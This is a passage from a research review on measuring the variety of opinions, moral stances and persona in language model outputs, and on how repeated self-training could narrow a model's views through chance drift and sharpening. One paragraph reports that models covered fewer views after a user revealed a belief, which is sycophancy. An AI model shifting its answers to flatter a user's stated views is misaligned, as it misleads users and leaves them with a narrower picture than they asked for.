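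In the version Karouzos and colleagues use, the similarity of two outputs is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs. It is 0 if all the outputs entail one another, 1 if they are all neutral towards one another, and above 1 if contradiction is more probable than entailment on average.

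A score near 1 can mean that the answers split evenly or that they all take the same side. Suppose 16 answers about the driver charge split evenly, and everyone on the same side gives the same reason. Of the 120 pairs, 64 contradict each other and 56 entail each other, so they nearly cancel out and the score is 1.07. Now suppose all 16 answers favour the charge for unrelated reasons, such as cleaner air and faster buses. These reasons neither entail nor contradict each other, so every pair is neutral and the score is 1. Reporting the shares of entailing, neutral and contradicting pairs separately would distinguish the two cases.

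High scores are also ambiguous, because a model may contradict itself either when it can argue both sides of a question or when it loses track of its own position. One of Karouzos and colleagues' models still contradicted itself on value-laden prompts after its answers had become much more alike by other measures. They could not tell whether it had kept a range of stances or had become incoherent.

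Length is also a problem for NLI models, because they learn from single sentences. For longer answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compare the first sentence of one with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can then look less alike than they are.

### Entropy over labels

A more direct approach is to have a model assign each text to a category and then compute the entropy of the categories' shares. Friedman and Dieng describe how researchers have long done this with generated images, using a classifier to identify what each image shows. The method requires a fixed list of categories. It is also a special case of the Vendi Score. If two texts have a similarity of 1 when they share a category and 0 otherwise, the Vendi Score equals e to the power of this entropy.

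The choice of categories decides what the score measures. A thousand favourable answers about the driver charge could have high entropy if they are labelled by the argument used, but their entropy would be 0 if they are labelled by the side taken. Entropy also ignores which category is most common. A split of 50% in support, 20% neutral and 30% opposed has 2.8 effective categories, and so does a split of 30% in support, 20% neutral and 50% opposed, so entropy would miss a shift from one to the other.

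Labelling errors can push the score either way. If all the answers favour the charge but the labelling model wrongly marks a tenth of them as neutral, the effective number of categories is 1.38 instead of 1. A labelling model that reads politely worded objections as neutral would miss a real minority of objections. A constant error rate does less harm when researchers compare rounds. But if self-training makes the answers more polite, the same labelling model may misread more of them each round, which would look like narrowing.

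Labelling models can also have biases unrelated to the text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked a language model which of two sets of sentences was more varied. They shuffled the order of the sets, but the model still chose the second one in 87% of cases. Without checking for the effect of order, they might have mistaken this bias for a judgement about variety. They solved the problem by having GPT-4o rate each set five times on a five-point scale and averaging the ratings.

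### Do the scores match human judgement?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran an early test of these measures. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, with content as different as possible. Each worker then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. For example, one prompt was a question from someone who had missed the first 20 minutes of something, and the rephrased set was five ways of saying that nothing much had happened. A good measure of variety in meaning should score the first set higher than the rephrased one.

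Tevet and Berant ran the test on story endings, replies to online comments and completions of three-word prompts. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking matched the intended level of variety, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
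| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than word counts, and people did better still. But when a model wrote the responses and the researchers varied its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, distinct-n followed the temperature more closely than the human ratings did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and has less effect on its content. Raising the temperature to restore lost variety may therefore improve the wording scores without bringing back any lost views.

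They also suggested testing measures on variety of sentiment in future work, for example by asking people to write film reviews that express a set number of different attitudes. That would come closer to testing stance.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 measures on sets of sentences that models had written from a few given words. Two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a walk in the park show that overlap scores can count rearranged phrases as variety. One set included a couple who went to the park without their dog and a dog that enjoys being walked. The other repeated the same outing with the phrases rearranged. Self-BLEU, an overlap score, rated the repetitive set as more varied, while an embedding-based Vendi Score rated it as less varied, at 1.9 compared with 2.7 for the other set.

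On the main dataset, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o's ratings about half the time, which is no better than guessing, while the embedding measures agreed 72% to 81% of the time. The dataset deliberately included nonsense and scrambled sentences, which widened the gap. On well-formed sentences, self-BLEU computed from three-word sequences agreed 67% to 74% of the time, and the Vendi Score of order 0.5 agreed 72% to 80% of the time. On a second dataset, where models explained why a statement made no sense, both kinds of measure agreed with the ratings about 77% of the time.

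GPT-4o's ratings matched human judgement on 80.6% of a sample of 70 pairs, and the five human judges agreed with one another only moderately. The test may therefore be unable to distinguish a measure that scores about 80% from a better one.

### Other standards for a good measure

Diversity measures can also be judged by how well they predict a model's performance after training, rather than by their agreement with human judgement. To test this, Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from the same source, using different selection methods, and fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on each one. They then correlated the datasets' scores on 11 diversity measures with the models' results on two tests of instruction following.

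The two vocabulary measures had weak negative correlations, as noted above. The others had much stronger correlations, with 0.76 for average cosine distance, 0.78 for the Vendi Score and 0.86 for partition entropy. Partition entropy sorts the embeddings into clusters and computes the entropy of the clusters' shares. It resembles label entropy, but its labels come from embeddings and so mostly follow topic.

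Each measure had its own errors. Distance measures overrated some datasets whose examples lay far apart and underrated those that covered the common subjects well. Summing all the distances also barely revealed duplicates, because the large distances between unrelated examples dominated the total. Yang and colleagues proposed NovelSum, a measure that gives more weight to an example's nearest neighbours and stretches distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where similar-looking examples can still teach different things. Its correlation with performance was 0.97.

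That is an impressive result for choosing training data, but it doesn't validate NovelSum or any of the other measures as a test of whether a model's opinions are narrowing, because a model can follow instructions well and still take the same side every time.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) propose *PLDiv*, a measure based on the shape of a collection. It can be pictured as balls growing at the same speed around every embedding. Whenever two balls touch, their groups merge, until only one group remains. The basic version of PLDiv squares the distance at which each merger happens, adds up the squares and divides by four. Texts in tight clusters merge at short distances, so they add much less to the total than isolated texts do.

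In one test, Ba and colleagues took 400 instructions and replaced up to three quarters of them with close neighbours of those that remained. PLDiv tracked the loss of variety more closely than the Vendi Score, distinct-1, distinct-2 or self-BLEU. But the researchers used embeddings to choose the neighbours, which favours measures that also use embeddings.

Another of their tests is closer to the problem of hidden narrowing. They took 90 pairs of different solutions to the same problem and gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's. By the end, both solutions followed the same reasoning in different words. Distinct-1 rose by only 0.5%. The Vendi Score fell by 4% and basic PLDiv by 9%, but the Vendi Score better predicted how many steps had been replaced. Another version of PLDiv detects loops, which form when two solutions start and end at the same point but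 take different routes. It fell by about 60% and predicted the number of replaced steps best.

A measure of opinion has to reflect how common each view is, as well as which views are present. PLDiv has a serious drawback here, because an exact copy of an answer merges with the original at distance zero and adds nothing to the score. A collection with 500 copies of one answer and 500 of its opposite therefore scores the same as one with 999 copies of the first and one of the second. Real answers are seldom exact copies, so the effect would usually be weaker.

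### Noise can look like variety

In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) studied ways to generate synthetic versions of private text, such as Reddit posts about financial hardship. One method they tested adds random noise during training so that the model can't memorise any one person's post. Small models trained this way wrote text with a self-BLEU close to zero and a very high share of different two-word sequences, which is excellent variety by these measures of wording.

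Ma and Rajtmajer's noisy text scored high on diversity but was almost useless for training. A model trained on it predicted the next word in real text correctly only about 5% of the time. Without the noise, the same method reached 18% and 24% on the Reddit posts with the two models they tried. They attribute the high diversity scores to the noise, which made the style drift without adding useful variety.

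Embeddings don't fully solve this problem. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write nonsensical sentences, the average embedding distance rose from 0.27 to 0.42. Scrambling the words of normal sentences raised the embedding distance only slightly, but raised the inverted self-BLEU from 0.80 to 0.97. A self-training loop that slowly damages a model's writing could therefore raise scores on several measures at once, even as the range of views the model expresses shrinks.

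On tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, Karouzos and colleagues measure variety twice, once across all outputs and once across only the correct ones. The difference shows how much of the variety came from mistakes. A question like the one about the driver charge has no correct answer to check against, so researchers have to screen the answers for coherence instead, without rejecting any merely for an unusual view.

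## How is variety of opinion, moral stance and persona measured, and against what standard?

To test whether a model's opinions have narrowed, researchers need to sort its answers by the side they take, count them and compare the result with a reference distribution. This is a spread of views or styles chosen as the standard, such as the same model's earlier answers, the results of an opinion poll or an ideal of balance. People disagree about which one a model should match.

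### From answers to a stance distribution

Researchers usually obtain a stance distribution in four steps:

1. They choose contested questions and word each one in several ways.
2. They put each question to the model many times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to differ.
3. A classifier, usually another language model, labels the stance of each answer.
4. They average the labels over all the questions on a topic, as Bhatia and colleagues do with V-PRISM, a set of prompts that came from people in 75 countries.

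A stance classifier can detect only the changes that its labels distinguish. The classifier in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) picks from "yes", "no", "both" and "other", so it separates a response that presents both sides from one that doesn't answer. A classifier limited to "support", "neutral" and "oppose" would probably label both responses neutral. A model that stopped explaining both sides and started refusing would then look unchanged.

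The effective number of stances summarises the distribution in one figure. It uses the same formula as the effective number of species, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of each stance.

| Support | Neutral | Oppose | Effective number of stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A model that moved from the second row to the third would still express all three stances but lose about a third of its effective variety. Detecting the rarest stance takes many answers, because a stance with a 2% share has an 82% chance of not appearing in ten answers and a 13% chance of not appearing in 100.

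Pooling answers across questions before computing the effective number can also change the result. Suppose a topic has two questions, each about a different proposal, and the model always supports one proposal and always opposes the other. Pooling the answers gives an even split between support and opposition, and an effective number of 2. Computing the number for each question and then averaging gives 1, because the model never varies its answer to either question. A pooled figure can therefore be high even when the model gives a fixed answer to every question.

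### Comparing a model with survey respondents

Opinion polls provide a ready-made reference distribution. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used them to build OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. It includes the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. To find a model's opinion, they looked at the probability it gave to each option's letter as the next word of its reply. They then scored how well the model matched people:

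alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability has to move along the scale of options to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

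The nine models tested differed from the US public on most topics about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback widened the gap. One OpenAI model trained this way, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models are now several generations old, so the scores are dated, but the method is still in use.

Alignment doesn't measure narrowing alone, because it also falls when a model's opinions shift. Suppose the public splits evenly between options 2 and 3 on a four-point scale. A model that always picks option 2 scores 0.83. A model that splits evenly between options 1 and 2 matches the public's spread but scores only 0.67. Studies of self-training therefore need to report the spread of a model's answers as well as their distance from the public's.

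Multiple-choice questions also force a model to make a choice it might not make in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues removed refusals before computing the opinion distribution and compared refusal rates separately, because the distribution alone doesn't show how often a model refuses. If a model declined 90 times out of 100 and split its other answers evenly, the distribution would be 50% for each side, and it would stay the same if refusals rose to 98. Models are also sensitive to prompt wording and option order, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with both changed and got similar results.

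### Knowing the spread without showing it

A developer can ask a model for its own answer many times, ask it once what percentage of people would give each answer, or read the probabilities it assigns to the letters of multiple-choice options. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that these methods measure three different quantities.

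Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, showed how much the first two can differ. They tested three pairs of models on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and a version post-trained to act as an assistant. In one test, a model answered each question in its own words as if it were a survey participant, and another model matched the answer to one of Pew's options. In the other test, the model directly predicted the percentage of respondents who chose each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real respondents' answers, so lower is better.

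| Model pair | Sampled answers: base | Sampled answers: post-trained | Predicted percentages: base | Predicted percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

When they answered as participants, two of the three post-trained models were further from the public than if they had given every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.582. This happened even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. The same two models predicted the public's answers better than their base versions did, so their own answers expressed less of the range of opinion than they could predict.

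For self-training, the sampled answers matter more because they become the training data. A model that can accurately describe a divided public may still generate a one-sided dataset.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked the models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Republicans or people on high incomes. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Prompting a post-trained model with different identities can therefore produce variety that partly comes from exaggerating group differences.

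### Moral questionnaires

Surveys of moral attitudes can serve as a reference in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they found 19 behaviours, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. For each country and behaviour, they compared the probability a model gave to a sentence calling the behaviour right with the probability it gave to one calling it wrong.

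On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. The models also failed to identify which topics divide countries most. But the largest model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A difference in sentence probabilities also isn't directly comparable to a person's rating. The comparison used each country's average answers, so it leaves out moral disagreement within a country.

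### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can reflect disagreement within one answer, across many answers, or only on request. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names and defines each of these.

| Kind | Definition | Example with the driver charge |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | An answer covers all the reasonable views | Each answer explains the cases for, against and for a charge with exemptions |
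| Distributional pluralism | The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 50% of residents favour the charge, so do 50% of the answers |
| Steerable pluralism | The model faithfully takes a perspective when asked | Asked to answer as a shopkeeper who opposes the charge, it argues that case well |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

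A model can have one kind of pluralism and lack another. If it gives the same balanced overview of the driver charge every time, it has excellent Overton pluralism, but its effective number of stances is 1. A model that argues for one side or the other at random might perfectly match the split in public opinion, even though none of its answers mentions that another side exists.

Distributional pluralism also depends on which population the model is compared with. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. A small overall distance can also hide the loss of a minority view. In another of their examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability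 is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people would choose.

### Coverage and validity

Overton pluralism calls for a comparison of two sets of views. Wu and Bodhwani write H for the views that people support and M for the views that the model expresses:

coverage = number of views in both M and H / number of views in H

validity = number of views in both M and H / number of views in M

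Suppose people hold six views on a question, and a model's answer presents five views, three of which are among those six. The answer's coverage is 3/6, or 0.5, and its validity is 3/5, or 0.6. Validity matters because a model could otherwise raise its coverage by listing every position it can invent.

It is hard to decide whether two views match. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* found that human views on the same question often repeat its key words, so embeddings can match one model-written view to several human ones. The paper masks the words taken from the question and allows each view only one match.

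OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking people whether an answer represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on each other's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A model counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4 out of 5.

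Participants held six views on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by its share of participants, the same answer would score 0.66.

Across all 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted version. Counting a view as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score only to 0.687, so using all eight would still leave out nearly a third of the views. In the weighted version, a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight real models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

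*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* scored open-ended answers against the claims people made in real discussions and found that models covered fewer views after a user revealed a belief. An evaluation that uses only neutral questions would miss this kind of sycophancy.

### Which ideas does a model leave out?

Topic saliency, meaning how often a model mentions each topic, can show which ideas are missing, which a coverage score doesn't. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured it in *Narrowing the Horizon*, a study of generative monoculture, in which a model's output varies much less than the data it learned from. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best or most promising solution to climate change. They used 64 wordings of the question, collected 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

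Post-training made renewable energy far more prominent. The odds of mentioning it were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in the smaller base models. An increase that large would take a topic from half of a model's answers to about 98% of them. Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy became less common, although some newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often. On poverty and homelessness, post-training made universal basic income and retraining more common, and reforms of renting and pensions less common.

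These results describe what models mention first. Many of the prompts asked for a single sentence about the best solution, so longer answers might have included the missing topics. Saliency also differs from stance, because a model can mention nuclear energy in order to reject it.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of human writing was covered by model responses, without defining any topics or views in advance. They converted human and model responses into embeddings and counted a human response as covered if a model response lay within a set distance of it. Because no sample of writing covers everything, they also measured how much of the human writing was covered by a second human sample of the same size.

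| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for common objects | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 |
| Words as unrelated as possible | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 |

The five models had much lower coverage than people did, and fell furthest behind on unusual responses. Their validity was high, with over 94% of their responses on each task close to something a person had written. The human benchmark is the most useful part of this design, because a coverage of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing that people reach 0.89. However, the models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and embeddings detect differences in subject and style better than differences in stance.

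### Balanced explanations, fixed decisions

A model can explain both sides fairly and still reach the same conclusion every time. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which may prevent harm but overrides the patient's autonomy. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 physicians answered each case once.

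The models' explanations mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, with both sides of each dilemma counted equally, but their decisions hardly varied. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of the decisions was zero, meaning that all ten answers recommended the same option in at least half the cases. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855 bits, which corresponds to an 18 to 7 split. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

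Chandak and colleagues checked whether the set-up had caused this consistency. When they removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended an option. Rewording the morally relevant sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original test. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%, so the models were responding to the content of the cases and not just to their phrasing.

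The comparison with physicians needs care because it sets one model's repeated answers against the answers of 25 different people. A single physician who faced the same case ten times might be just as consistent. The models also differed from one another. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and each physician gave to four values, including autonomy and avoiding harm, and found that the variety among models did not differ significantly from the variety among physicians. The concern is that a hospital using one model would give all its patients advice from the same source, whereas a patient who sees a doctor can get a second opinion from another.

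The estimated value weights are less certain than the decisions. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. A study of self-training could avoid this uncertainty by counting how often decisions change between rounds, as well as checking which values the explanations mention. Judged by their explanations alone, these models would have appeared to consider a wide range of values.

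### Measuring persona

Persona has no fixed set of positions to count, so researchers often start from a named trait such as sycophancy. They describe the trait to a judge model and have it rate each response, for example from 0 to 100. As with stances, the average rating shows whether the trait has grown stronger, but not whether responses have become more alike. It would also count as narrowing if a model stopped varying its tone between a grieving user and a programmer, since a warm reply to the first and a brisk reply to the second may both be appropriate.

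Trait scores detect changes only in the traits researchers thought to name. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can pick up other changes by counting features such as sentence length, punctuation and common words. Some studies also measure perplexity (how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model) and burstiness (how unevenly language patterns cluster in it). Dhingra (2026) notes in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that low scores on both often accompany smooth but repetitive writing that readers recognise as AI-generated.

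Stylometry works best alongside a judge model, because style and subject are hard to separate. Yang, Wenger and So used both on their fan fiction to compare 1,085 human passages that one model had covered with 915 it had missed. The covered passages had more of the original characters and settings, and more dialogue. The missed ones more often used fragmentary prose or included characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Feature counts alone could have detected the fragments, but recognising an outside character requires some knowledge of the books.

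Researchers can also measure a trait from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations for responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction associated with the trait, and a new response's position along it serves as a trait score. This method requires access to the model's weights. The direction may reflect something that merely accompanies the trait, such as longer replies, and further training can change what it represents. A rise in the score is therefore more convincing if the text has visibly changed too.

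Post-trained models give uniform answers in surveys. Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss the possibility that post-training gives the model a single assistant character, so when asked to answer as someone else, such as a Republican voter, it gives the assistant's impression of that person. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training makes all output less varied without involving a persona. Checking the model's activations to see whether different identities share the same internal representations could help distinguish the two.

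### Should a model match the spread of human views?

Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity. Disagreement is information about what people value, but standard training on human preferences treats it as noise by fitting a model to the average preference. Exposure to different ideas also improves deliberation, and many societies value pluralism for its own sake. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, adds that rare cases often matter more than their frequency suggests. A self-driving car's safety depends on how it handles unusual situations, and outliers can lead scientists to new discoveries. On this view, losing an opinion that 2% of people hold could reduce a model's usefulness by far more than 2%.

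A model that matched public opinion would also express the public's prejudices, in proportion to how common they are. Santurkar and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, which they offer for examining models, not as a training target. Sorensen and colleagues accept the objection too, and suggest limiting a model to reasonable answers. They also concede that nobody knows which population a general-purpose assistant should represent, and that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Limiting models to reasonable answers would keep out the worst views, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. Peter and colleagues, who want models to preserve a wide range of ideas, say it remains unresolved who decides which ideas are valuable.

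Others want models to be neutral. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral response by the approval it gets from people on each side, and argue that matching the distribution of public opinion doesn't make a model neutral. They first set aside any response if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval. Suppose three responses on the driver charge get approval scores from supporters and opponents of 80 and 40, 65 and 63, and 50 and 50. The third is set aside because both sides prefer the second. The second has a smaller gap than the first, so it is the neutral response.

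Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate responses on 20 divisive issues. Responses with a short paragraph for each side did best. Approval of these responses differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and it was less than 10% lower than approval of responses that argued only for the rater's own side. This is strong evidence that balance need not alienate committed users. By this standard, a model could also succeed by giving the same balanced response every time, although its effective number of stances would be 1.

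Poole-Dayan and colleagues reply that an answer can seem neutral because it is bland and leaves out minority views. Across seven models, those that covered more views tended to seem less politically neutral (a correlation of −0.41), though seven models are too few to establish a general rule. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's view can lose another group's approval and that longer answers are harder to read. They think some widely used AI systems should be neutral, but not every AI system.

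Another argument for uniformity is that some kinds of question call for it. Dhingra argues that variation is good or bad only for a given purpose. If a model gives different answers to a factual question, some of them are wrong, and a model isn't safe if its safety depends on how a request is phrased. Users also expect a model to stay consistent, within a conversation, with what it has learned about their preferences. The same reasoning supports a stable character and consistent answers on moral claims as well established as the claim that racism is wrong. But it doesn't extend to every moral question. Dhingra treats convergence on one culture's values as a failure of representation, and Rios-Sialer warns that safety training can also make a model more uniform unintentionally.

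*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training mostly removes irrelevant or unhelpful text and gathers into one long answer the points that a base model would have spread over several. If so, some of the apparent loss of variety between answers reflects an increase in variety within each one. This explanation works well for open-ended questions that call for information, but less well when the model has to take a position. In the medical dilemmas, the explanations covered both sides, but the recommendations still hardly varied.

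Whether a self-training loop is judged to have improved a model or harmed it can depend on the standard used. Suppose a model's answers on the driver charge start at 50% in support, 20% neutral and 30% opposed, and after several rounds every answer is the same fair summary of both sides. The effective number of stances has fallen from 2.8 to 1. A researcher who uses the model to simulate residents would call that a failure, while Stray and colleagues might well call it an improvement. If every answer favoured the charge instead, the model would do worse by distributional pluralism, Overton pluralism and balanced approval.

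## Why might repeated self-training narrow a model's views?

Training a model on its own text could narrow its views in at least four ways. Some views can disappear by chance, the model can overproduce its most common answer, a judge can keep selecting answers that favor one side, and each round can pull the model back towards tendencies it had before self-training began. The four need different remedies, so it matters which one is causing the narrowing.

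A toy model makes the differences easier to see. It tracks only the share of answers that favour the driver charge, leaving out neutral answers. Its figures are illustrations, not forecasts for any real model.

### Chance loss

Suppose a share p of the model's answers favour the charge. The developer draws N independent answers and trains the next model on them, and that model reproduces their split exactly. On average the new share is still p, but luck moves it up or down, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The quantity p(1 − p) is a simple measure of spread, largest at an even split and zero when the answers are unanimous. On average it shrinks by the same factor every round:

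expected spread after t rounds = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/N)^t

With 100 independent answers per question, ten rounds remove about 10% of the spread. With ten answers per question, they remove 65%.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the biological formulas to chains of models, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves the matching result for word frequencies in simple text generators. On average, drift moves support for a view neither up nor down, but a view whose support reaches zero stays there. If a loop starts at 70% support and runs until the answers are unanimous, it ends in full support 70% of the time and in full opposition the other 30%.

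Repeating the experiment would show whether the model is losing views by chance. If it is, separate runs should drift in different directions, and more data should slow the drift. If ten runs all move towards support, or if ten times as much data makes no difference, chance is not the main cause.

N is hard to estimate. Answers that share random numbers, as in the faulty runs that Liu and Han traced, are not independent, so 100 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But a model can carry over what it learns from answers on related topics, such as parking fees or fuel tax, which raises the effective number. With 10,000 independent answers, ten rounds would remove only 0.1% of the spread. Chance loss is therefore a weak explanation for a large shift on a topic that the training data cover well, though it better explains why rare views disappear.

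A small amount of human text can counter drift. By Gilestro's formula, if each round adds m human samples to a much larger number of model samples, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the human level. One human sample per round preserves two thirds of human diversity and ten preserve 95%, however much synthetic text is added. Preserving rare views takes more human text. A round needs about 100 human answers to have a 63% chance of including a view that one person in a hundred holds. The human samples also have to cover the right subject. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the human samples on one topic saved about half of its rare items, while spreading them evenly saved 7%.

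A lexical filter affects chance loss mainly by changing N, the number of answers used for training in each round. The 58% discard rate reported by Kim and colleagues was for instructions, but if a filter removed the same share of answers and the developer didn't replace them, N would fall from 100 to 42 and the loss over ten rounds would rise from 10% to 21%. Pipelines that keep generating until they reach a target size avoid this increase, but no filter can bring back a view that the model has stopped writing.

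### Sharpening

A model sharpens when it gives the most common answer more often than that answer appears in its training data. The toy model represents this by raising the odds of the majority view to the power 1.25 each round. A majority view with 70% support has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. After one round the odds become 2.88, or 74% support. Support reaches 84% after three rounds and 93% after five.

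Sampling temperature is one possible cause of narrowing. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) show in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two outputs to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.8 gives an exponent of 1.25. They prove that if a model's output keeps entering its training data, any temperature other than 1 eventually ruins the model unless it also gets enough outside data. The output collapses to a few items at temperatures below 1 and spreads evenly over many, including bad ones, at temperatures above 1.

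Outside data stops the narrowing partway. Suppose 30% of each round's training data comes from a human source fixed at 70% support, and the rest comes from the model. Because the model sharpens the data it trains on, its answers settle near 87% support, while the training data settle near 82%, the weighted average of the two sources.

| Rounds | Sharpening alone | Training data with 30% human text |
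|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 74% | 73% |
| 3 | 84% | 77% |
| 5 | 93% | 79% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 81% |

With 10% human text the training data would settle near 94%, and with 50% near 75%. Slowing sharpening therefore depends on the share of human text, while slowing drift depends on the number of human samples. Ten human answers among 10,000 would almost stop drift but hardly slow sharpening. Even if the human text is evenly split, a loop with an exponent of 1.25 and less than 20% human text that starts near an even split will move towards one side and stay there.

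Not all real learners sharpen. Gilestro ran several small networks through the same self-training loop. Two sequence generators did the opposite: they gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator did sharpen, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds when it had no real data. It kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was real.

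Temperature also acts on words, and a stance may depend on many of them. Suppose a model begins its favourable answers in seven ways, each with a probability of 10%, and begins every opposing answer in the same way, with a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 0.8, the opposing opening becomes more likely relative to each of the others. Support falls from 70% to 64% after one round and to 45% after three, which makes the original minority view the majority. A setting that makes a model's phrasing more predictable can therefore move its opinions either way.

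In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) tested the effect of temperature by training GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. Every measure of word variety fell when the training text was generated at a temperature of 0.70 and rose when it was generated at 1.25. In the idealised theory, measures that account for how common each word is should switch from loss to gain at 1. In practice, the switch came at 0.93 for the dominance of the most common word and at 1.04 for the number of different words. At a temperature of 1, texts of equal length had 24% fewer different words after nine rounds, but the common words had become less dominant. Srivastava measured words, not stances, so these results support the general mechanism but do not show that opinions sharpen.

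A lexical filter that accepts majority and minority answers at equal rates doesn't change the odds between them, so the next round sharpens those odds as before. To hold the split at 70%, the filter would have to accept majority answers at 81% of the rate for minority answers. It might do that by accident, but its rule isn't designed to do so. Sharpening can also occur without a filter.

If sharpening is the cause, whichever side starts ahead should gain. A loop that starts at 70% support and one that starts at 70% opposition should then shift in opposite directions. If both move towards support, something other than sharpening must be the cause.

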